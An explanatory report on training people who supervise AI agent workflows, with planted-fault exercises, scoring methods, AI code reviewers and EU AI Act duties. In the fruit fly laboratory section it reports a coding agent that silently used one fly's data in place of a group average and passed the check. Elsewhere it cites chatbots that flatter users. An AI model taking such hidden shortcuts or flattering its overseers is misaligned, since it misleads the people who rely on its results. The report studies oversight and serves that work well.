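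Kieras concludes in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that knowing how a device works helps because people can infer the exact steps from that knowledge, while knowing general principles does not help. This would explain most of the conflicting results. For example, a supervisor who knows that step four expects a price without tax can check whether the price it receives includes tax. It is also true that errors often arise at hand-offs, but training that teaches this must also explain what to compare.

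### Practised and unfamiliar faults

The obvious way to teach fault diagnosis is to have trainees repeat it until it becomes routine, and this works well for the faults they practise. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues tested whether it also helps with faults that trainees haven't practised. Forty students completed the experiment, which used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They had to keep five quantities, such as oxygen and cabin pressure, within normal ranges and diagnose any fault.

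All students trained for about three and a quarter hours on the same five faults. One group practised each fault five times with fixed instructions. Another practised each fault three times, focusing alternately on stabilising the system and finding the fault. A third group did the same, but the trainer also paused the simulation and asked what state a quantity was in, what that meant and what to do next.

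No method was best overall. The drill group diagnosed practised faults better than new ones, while the group that answered questions did better on new faults. This difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance for speed, but the evidence for accuracy was weaker and met only a lenient statistical standard. The questions were supposed to improve situation awareness, but the groups scored about the same on a test of it, so it isn't clear why the questions helped.

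The result matters because engineers usually fix a fault once they know about it, so a supervisor who has practiced catching the tax error twenty times will probably not encounter it at work.

### Seeing the automation fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied a problem closer to supervising an AI agent. They gave 24 engineering students a later version of the same life-support simulation, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the students knew the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Students had to look up certain information to verify a diagnosis. After training, the researchers recorded how much of it they looked up before accepting each diagnosis.

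Students who had seen the aid fail checked more than those who had only heard that it might, but still less than they needed to. The experiment also did not establish that seeing the aid fail stopped people from following a wrong recommendation. With 12 students in each group, even a fall from four such mistakes to one could easily be chance. The students who followed wrong advice tended to be those who had checked least, so more checking is a sensible aim for training, though it does not guarantee that people will avoid these mistakes.

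One afternoon of practice on planted faults may not keep people careful for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, any extra vigilance after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly, although the evidence for this was thin. Trainers should therefore plan repeat sessions.

### Learning by making errors

In error management training, people explore a task with little guidance and are told that errors are a useful part of learning. When something goes wrong, they try to work out why and recover on their own. Conventional training uses step-by-step instructions to prevent errors.

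A 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of this method, with 2,183 participants. It reports effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

| Performance measured | Effect | Share of the comparison group that the average trainee would beat |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.44 | 67% |
| Tasks similar to those in training | 0.20 | 58% |
| Tasks that need a new solution | 0.80 | 79% |

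During training, people who were encouraged to make errors did slightly worse than the others. A trainer who judges the method by how smoothly the session goes would therefore reject it, even though it prepares people better for new tasks.

In many of the studies, people learned to use computer programs and studied their own errors. Finding an error that someone else has planted in a workflow is a different task, so a trainer shouldn't expect an effect of 0.80 in the workplace. But as Burkolter and colleagues also found, methods that made people work out what was happening helped more with unfamiliar problems than following instructions did. Trainees should therefore have time to follow a wrong lead before the trainer explains the fault.

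### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose several kinds of training for people who oversee agents. Their paper reports no trial of these methods, but other research is relevant to some of them.

A company plants known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in an agent's live output. A supervisor who misses one may get a break, a different task or more training. Airports have used the same idea for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies screeners whether they noticed.

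In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether these results can measure an individual screener's skill. They recommended combining many results per person and using a large, representative set of pictures. The closest evidence for AI agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first-round results. Every participant saw their results, so practice alone may explain part of the gain.

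**Regular unaided practice** means that the supervisor does the underlying work without the agent from time to time. In a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, people who had controlled a system by hand were better at detecting its failures when they later monitored it under automatic control. The experiment used a steering task, so it is weak evidence about paperwork.

There is also some evidence that skills fade without practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies. The doctors then found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and it did not test whether unaided practice prevents the decline. The shop could still try such practice, since it takes little time. The supervisor could calculate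 ten refunds a month by hand, starting from the customer's message and the payment record.

Critical-evaluation training teaches supervisors which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and how to weigh an agent's claims against outside evidence. Any specific checks it teaches resemble the diagnostic rules that helped Shepherd's trainees with new failures. If the course only tells people to be sceptical, they may reject more correct work without finding more errors.

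**Self-monitoring training** teaches supervisors to notice when their attention is slipping. People are poor judges of whether they have missed something, but Dissanayake's participants rated themselves more thorough on the tasks where they fixed the defect. "Was I as thorough as usual?" may therefore be a better question to teach than "Am I sure?" The experiment measured these ratings but did not try to improve them.

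Software companies use a related practice, the failure drill. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, so engineers have to build services that survive the shutdowns. At Google, engineers play through a past incident in an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune, while a colleague describes how the system responds to each action. A drill can test the organisation as well as the person. If Knight Capital had rehearsed a runaway trading program, its staff might have discovered that they had no written rule for when to disconnect it. Companies don't run these drills as experiments, and a successful drill doesn't show how much the engineers learned from earlier ones.

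### A one-day programme for the refund workflow

The exercises below combine the more promising parts of this research and would take about a day. Nobody has tested this combination. The shop would need a copy of the workflow that cannot send money, and a trainer who knows the planted faults.

#### Predicting the effect of a changed step

The trainee receives the table of hand-offs and a proposed change. For example, the change might make step four take the price from the shop's database, where prices exclude tax, instead of from the customer's message. This corrects the jacket refund to 120 euros, which is the price of 100 euros plus 20% tax. But the database stores list prices, without voucher discounts. A customer who used a 10% voucher paid 90 euros plus tax, or 108 euros, and would now be refunded 120 euros.

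Before running the changed copy, the trainee writes down the expected refund for a full-price jacket, a jacket bought with a voucher and a tax-free book, and then what the weekly job will learn from those refunds. Because the predictions are written down, the trainee can't revise them unnoticed after seeing the results. Jonassen and Hung recommend a similar exercise, in which a simulator makes learners state a hypothesis before each test and then explain the result.

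#### Finding planted interaction errors

The trainee reviews 12 runs with their traces and decides which are wrong. Half of them are correct, but the trainee doesn't know how many. The planted faults should disagree in different ways:

| What one step provides | What another step assumes | A case that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A price in pounds | A price in euros | A customer who paid in pounds |
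| The total for an order | The price of one item | An order of two jackets, one returned |
| The date of the customer's message | The date the customer sent the goods back | A parcel posted in time and a message sent too late |
| A search result that shows an earlier refund | Nothing, because the payment step ignores the result | A second request for the same item |

The trainer lets the trainee pursue a wrong explanation for a few minutes and then asks what evidence would have ruled it out.

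#### Tracing the errors back

The trainee traces each error back to the hand-off where it arose, repairs the copy and runs the case again. The repair must not break a case that previously came out correct. Finally, the trainee lists the past refunds and records that the fault may have affected.

#### Repeating the exercise on an unfamiliar workflow

The trainee then does the same with a workflow from another business, such as a hotel's booking system. One step counts a stay from Monday to Friday as five days, and the next treats that number as nights and charges 80 euros for each. The guest pays 400 euros for four nights that should cost 320. Knowing about refunds doesn't help here, so a trainee who finds the error has probably learned to compare the two sides of a hand-off. Rouse and Hunt studied this kind of practice for equipment repair in 1984 and found it workable, though its effects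 were more complicated than they had expected.

### Judging whether the training worked

A test needs many more runs than the exercises. Suppose a trainee reviews 40 runs, 20 of them with a planted fault, and catches 14 of the 20, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 48% to 85%. The trainee may be missing anywhere from about one fault in seven to about half of them. Narrowing the range to ten points either side would take about 80 faults. At five minutes per run, even the 40-run test takes more than three hours.

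The score also means little without the false alarms. These three trainees reviewed the same 40 runs, and the last two columns apply their rates to a day with 29 faulty and 271 correct refunds:

| Trainee | Faults caught | Correct runs flagged | Correct refunds flagged in a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 | 60% |
| Ben | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 81 | 20% |
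| Carl | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 271 | 10% |

Carl catches every fault because he rejects every run. A simple correction is to subtract the share of correct runs that trainees flag from the share of faults they catch. Anna then scores 65 points, Ben 40 and Carl zero.

The same subtraction helps when comparing results before and after training. If Ben caught nine faults and flagged one correct run before the course, his score was already 40. He now catches five more faults because he has become more suspicious, but he is no better at telling wrong runs from right ones. A course full of planted faults could easily have this effect.

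The two tests must use different runs, or trainees may remember the answers. But then one test may be harder than the other. In the experiment by Burkolter and colleagues, students controlled the system best two weeks after training, but diagnosed faults worst in that same session. Each session used a different selection of faults, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this. To balance any difference between the tests, the shop can give half of the trainees test A before the course and test B after it, and the other half the reverse.

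Some faults in the final test should be of types that never came up in training, and the shop should score these separately. A further test six weeks later would show how much the supervisors retain.

Even then, trainees may improve just because they have taken the test before. A proper trial would randomly assign some supervisors to a comparison group that spends the day on ordinary work or a lecture about the workflow. Both groups would take the same tests. If catch rates typically vary by about 16 percentage points around the average, the trial needs roughly 18 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain. Few companies employ that many supervisors, so several would have to run the trial together.

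Test results probably also overstate how many faults people would catch in ordinary work, because half of the test runs are wrong. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Planting a few faults in ordinary work therefore gives a more realistic catch rate. At two a week, the shop would have 20 results after ten weeks.

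A supervisor's catch rate on planted faults could be used to correct an audit. If the supervisor finds that 4% of refunds are wrong and catches 70% of planted faults, the true error rate is about 5.7%. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone puts the true rate between 4.7% and 8.3%. The correction also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Trainees who learn only the planted patterns

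According to Jonassen and Hung, experienced troubleshooters rely less on reasoning about the system and more on recognising cases they have seen before. This makes them fast, but if all their cases come from one trainer, they may learn that trainer's habits. A supervisor who practises only on currency and tax mismatches may stop checking dates. Planted faults may also have giveaways, such as round amounts or invented customers with similar names.

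The trainer can take new faults from real incidents, change the products and amounts each time, and stop using a fault once people start to discuss it with each other. The trainer can also ask someone who doesn't know the workflow to pick out the planted cases. If that person does better than chance, a supervisor could also spot them without having learned anything about hand-offs.

### Planted errors that escape

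A planted fault that the supervisor misses can cause the kind of error the training is meant to prevent. If the supervisor approves a planted refund of 144 euros, the money can go out to a customer, and the refund can enter the refund record and affect the eligibility rule. Airport screeners can train without this risk because the planted weapon exists only on the screen.

The safest arrangement is to show the supervisor a realistic case with no payment instruction attached. If the fault has to go through the real workflow, step five needs a separate block on that case that works even if the supervisor approves the refund. Someone other than the supervisor keeps a list of planted cases and, before each weekly update, checks that none of them is in the payment or refund records.

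Supervisors should learn that a case was planted as soon as they have decided on it. Otherwise someone may waste an afternoon looking for the cause, or write to a customer who doesn't exist. Before deciding, supervisors have to treat every suspicious refund as real, because someone who thinks "that's probably one of the tests" might let a real error through.

### Results that become staff surveillance

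Records of who missed which faults also show how employees perform. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company could reuse such data to evaluate staff, and that the measure would suffer from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If the shop paid a bonus for every planted fault caught, its supervisors would have good reason to flag everything, or to look for signs that a fault had been planted instead of looking for errors.

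The numbers are also too small to rank people. If one supervisor catches 14 of 20 planted faults and another catches 11, the difference could easily be luck. Mitchell and colleagues call missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement", but a single miss is weak evidence. A supervisor who normally catches 70% of faults has an 83% chance of missing at least one of five planted faults, even when no more tired than usual. Before treating misses as a reason for a break or more training, a company should look for a drop below the person's usual catch rate over many faults.

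Using the results for discipline would also undermine the training, since error management depends on people being willing to make mistakes and talk about them. The shop should agree with its staff beforehand who sees individual results, and for how long. In a large company, managers could receive only the team's total. If the shop has just one supervisor, that total is the individual result, so the agreement would have to rule out using it to decide pay or dismissal.

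## Choosing between training people and changing the workflow

The people running a workflow can train its supervisor, simplify the workflow, automate some of the checks, or give the supervisor more time and authority. Changing the workflow usually works better for errors that someone has already anticipated, while training and review time are mainly useful for unanticipated errors.

### Four remedies for the tax error

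Suppose the shop's supervisor reviews ten of the day's 300 refunds at random, after payment, and notices 40% of the errors in them, about the rate in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Each wrong refund then has a 1 in 75 chance of revealing the fault behind it, so on average the shop pays 75 wrong refunds before anyone notices. If each is 24 euros too high, the remedies compare like this:

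| Remedy | Wrong refunds before discovery | Money overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 1,800 euros |
| Training that raises the catch rate to 70% | 43 | 1,030 euros |
| Twice as many reviews | 38 | 900 euros |
| Both of these | 21 | 510 euros |
| A program that compares every full refund with the payment record | 0 | 0 |
| A typed field for "price with tax" | 0 | 0 |

If the fault affects 30 refunds a day, the shop pays 75 wrong refunds in two and a half days. If it affects one a week, reaching 75 takes almost a year and a half.

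Training takes about a day, plus refreshers, while ten more reviews a day take 50 minutes, or about 180 hours a year. But the 70% is a hope, because no study described so far has shown that training raises a workflow supervisor's catch rate that much.

A typed field removes the error. Step one must label each price as "price with tax" or "price without tax", and step four accepts only a price without tax. The workflow won't run until an engineer adds a conversion, so nobody has to notice the mismatch. Step one can still put an amount in the wrong field, for instance when a customer doesn't mention tax, but a test of step one can find that error because it occurs within a single step.

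Simplifying the workflow can go further by removing the hand-off for full refunds. The shop can pay back what its payment record shows for the item, so it needs neither a price from the message nor a tax calculation, and steps one and four can no longer use different prices. Partial refunds still need the calculation, such as when a customer keeps a damaged jacket at a discount.

An automatic comparison with the payment record also stops the 144 euros, along with wrong amounts that have other causes, such as a wrong tax rate. It does not catch an ineligible customer who gets the right amount.

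Once someone has found an error, their authority to act on it matters. A supervisor who notices the overpayment on Friday evening but needs a manager's permission to suspend the weekly job may not be able to stop it before it learns from the wrong amounts over the weekend.

Training can help because typed fields and fixed checks only cover mismatches that an engineer has foreseen. If one step writes 4 March as 4/3 and another reads it as 3 April, a field for tax won't catch the error, but a supervisor who has practised comparing the two sides of a hand-off might.

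### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that a company can simply train people and then rely on them. Their argument, which builds on Bainbridge's, has four premises:

1. Catching an agent's errors takes critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a current picture of what the agent is doing.
2. People lose these abilities when they use automation for a long time, because they practise them less.
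3. Current agent systems make this worse. They ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.
4. Developers may train later systems on users' approvals. Careless approvals then reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens oversight further.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that current ways of building and deploying agents harm oversight.

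The first of these premises has the strongest support, and it fits the finding that advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people who used AI to do a task, such as one that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that result initial, and writing an essay with help differs from supervising a workflow. The Polish colonoscopy study described earlier is more relevant because it measured doctors' performance, but it was observational.

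The third premise rests partly on developers' own accounts and on interviews like those by Dhanorkar and colleagues. These show that people take shortcuts, but not that the same people were once better at oversight. If working with agents quickly ruined people's ability to check them, experienced users should have done worse in Dissanayake's experiment. Experience made no detectable difference, but the study was small and the experienced users may have been more able to begin with.

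Evidence supports only parts of the feedback loop in the fourth premise. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots endorsed users' behaviour more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the flattering chatbots. They present the whole loop, from tired overseers to worse agents, as a possibility and cite no study that followed all of it.

The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence concerns delegating work, not overseeing it. The difference affects what a company should do. If supervisors lose skill because they no longer calculate refunds, doing a few by hand each month might be enough. But if they are worn out by hours of approvals, the company needs to add breaks, rotate staff or require fewer approvals.

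Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, only one of which is training. The others mostly change the work. For example, a reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's, or a company bars people from giving approvals they would gain from. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotations still work after a person's judgement has started to decline. A course that teaches people to notice their own fatigue depends on that judgement.

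### Three objections and their replies

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that reports of mental decline are already appearing, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The difference from search engines is real, but the reports are mostly self-assessments. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment improved after they saw their results, which suggests that people can adapt if someone tells them what they missed, though supervisors rarely get that feedback in ordinary work.

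Others think better tools, such as clearer explanations and richer logs, will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they reply that people have to use their weakened judgement to evaluate an explanation, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display prevents the fatigue of a long session. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, poor explanations made programmers more confident, which supports the reply on explanations. The reply works less well against tools that need no attention, such as the typed field. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks of this kind in their own list, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

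The last objection is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety rules require oversight now. They also argue that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail, and that training on users' preferences can't fix this if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers. The tax error suggests another reply, because steps one and four already do what their designers wanted, so aligning each of them better wouldn't fix it. A more capable agent that handled the whole refund might notice the mismatch, but using one would change the workflow.

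### Agents in a fruit fly laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes oversight in a computational biology laboratory where the team tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine analyses. Passi also worked on the paper with Mitchell and on the developer interviews, so the three works are not independent.

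In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the substitution only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. A shop that compares refunds with payments could similarly miss a step that approves every request from regular customers if all their claims that week happened to be valid.

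Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The agent had to combine the leg's speed with a separate record of when the fly was walking. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. Like the tax error, this error comes from mixing two conventions that are each reasonable.

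The lead researcher had a quick check for such analyses. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should too. The check exposes many serious mistakes within seconds, but it would miss a shift of one frame because the lines would still alternate. To catch that, someone has to know about the numbering or compare the labels with the video.

The team debated how much of the method to specify in the instructions. An agent given minimal instructions had to guess more of the method and did slightly worse in one small experiment. But the run cost more with detailed instructions, and by writing them the scientists had already done part of the work they wanted to test.

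Passi and Singh conclude that humans in the loop can intervene in time only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. They argue that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell when to press it. Without these conditions, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

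Their advice to companies that use agents is mostly about time and authority. A company should decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and should count this as part of the job. It should also insist on access to the logs before buying a system.

This is sensible advice, but the fieldwork doesn't test it. It covers one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how often such errors occurred or whether a different arrangement caught more of them. The team also didn't watch its agents live, so the cases are better evidence about checking finished work than about monitoring.

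### What automated reviewers catch

If people lack the time to review everything, a second AI system could do it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well this works for computer code. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source programs that had each introduced a known bug. An AI reviewer examined each change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

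Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.8 caught about 58%, and Opus 4.6, which was five months older than Opus 5, caught 47.7%. Because models are improving so quickly, the July 2026 figures probably already understate what the newest ones can do.

The bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had flagged half of them in comments before the change went live and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, so the two together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. That figure assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew an AI system was also checking.

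AI reviewers can also check material that people don't have time to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. One AI reviewer found a possible error in a paper's main data by reading the raw code, which a scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened.

The reviewers did worse when recognizing a bug required knowledge of the program beyond the changed lines. On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, where such bugs were more common, performance fell by up to 25.5%. This suggests that reviewers may also struggle with interaction errors, which by definition are not visible in any single step. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%.

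Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewers' other comments were correct. *PROBE* (2026), which had agents search whole programs for bugs, gives some idea of the extra work. The agents generally reported real bugs, but the best set-up found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at most 8.1% of any set-up's reports matched one of those bugs. A supervisor might get a long list of real but unimportant problems.

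### Blind spots shared with the system

Two checkers with the same blind spot are worth little more than one, as the earlier calculation showed. Recent results are mixed on whether using a model from another company solves this problem.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

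In Yang's experiment, mixing models did not catch more bugs. Three combined reviews by GPT-5.6-sol caught 60.8% of the bugs, while combined reviews by three different models caught 59.8%.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that when an auditor from another model family and the original judge were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with one in three if they had picked wrong verdicts at random. Two large models from different families made more similar errors than any other pair. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and the vendors' more advanced versions shared those errors.

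The information available to a checker may matter more than who made the checker. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both wrongly described it as behaving as intended. The shop's checker likewise needs the payment record to detect that 144 euros is too much.

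### Who supervises the checkers

An AI checker is another step that can fail, so someone has to check it. Shen, Zhang and Wang are open about how hard this is, even in research, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers they tested, and it also wrote the analysis scripts and computed every statistic. For one of their questions, Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the reviews, and Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. The researchers reviewed the analysis as a whole, but no person checked those classifications.

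A third model supervising the second would also need checking, so the chain has to end in something a person can verify directly. A program that compares a refund with a payment is a few lines long, and an engineer can read it and test it with a handful of cases. Nobody can read a language model this way, so the shop has to test it as it would test a supervisor, with a mix of planted faults and correct cases. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build such a test from their own past bugs, and the shop could use its past wrong refunds.

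They would let AI systems work without human review only on small changes with minor consequences. For anything more serious, they want a person to make the final decision. For example, a shop could let an automatic check approve small refunds, but not a new eligibility rule affecting thousands of customers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. Three of its articles concern the people who supervise these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 4 and postponed the other two:

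| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in the new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Suitable people to carry out the oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

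Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's training and experience and how they will use the system. Under the new text, companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Legislators made the change because they thought a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

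Article 14 is about design. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act's oversight rules as requiring that people be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and override or reverse it. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A company that trains its supervisors but gives them no power to stop the system would not meet this standard. That wording doesn't define "necessary" or require a test of whether supervisors can find errors.

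The December 2027 date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its date is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop probably has only the duty under Article 4. It could meet that duty with a general course on language models that would not help anyone find the tax error.

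### Where the shop should start

The shop should begin with the errors it already knows about. It can take the amount of a full refund from the payment record, use typed fields where it still has to calculate, and block any full refund that differs from the payment. It should also put in writing that the supervisor may hold payments and suspend the weekly job without asking anyone, which takes almost no effort.

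How much to spend on training depends on how many planted faults the supervisor misses. At ten reviews a day, a supervisor who catches 20% lets through an average of 150 wrong refunds before discovering a fault. Training that raised the rate to 50% would cut this average to 60. If the supervisor already catches 80%, raising the rate to 90% would only cut the average from 38 to 33, and the money would be better spent on more reviews.

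Training should come first where the supervisor can't change the workflow, for instance because another company runs it, or where the steps change so often that fixed checks soon become outdated. Even then, the supervisor needs access to a source that the workflow did not produce, because training can't supply facts about individual cases, such as what a customer paid.
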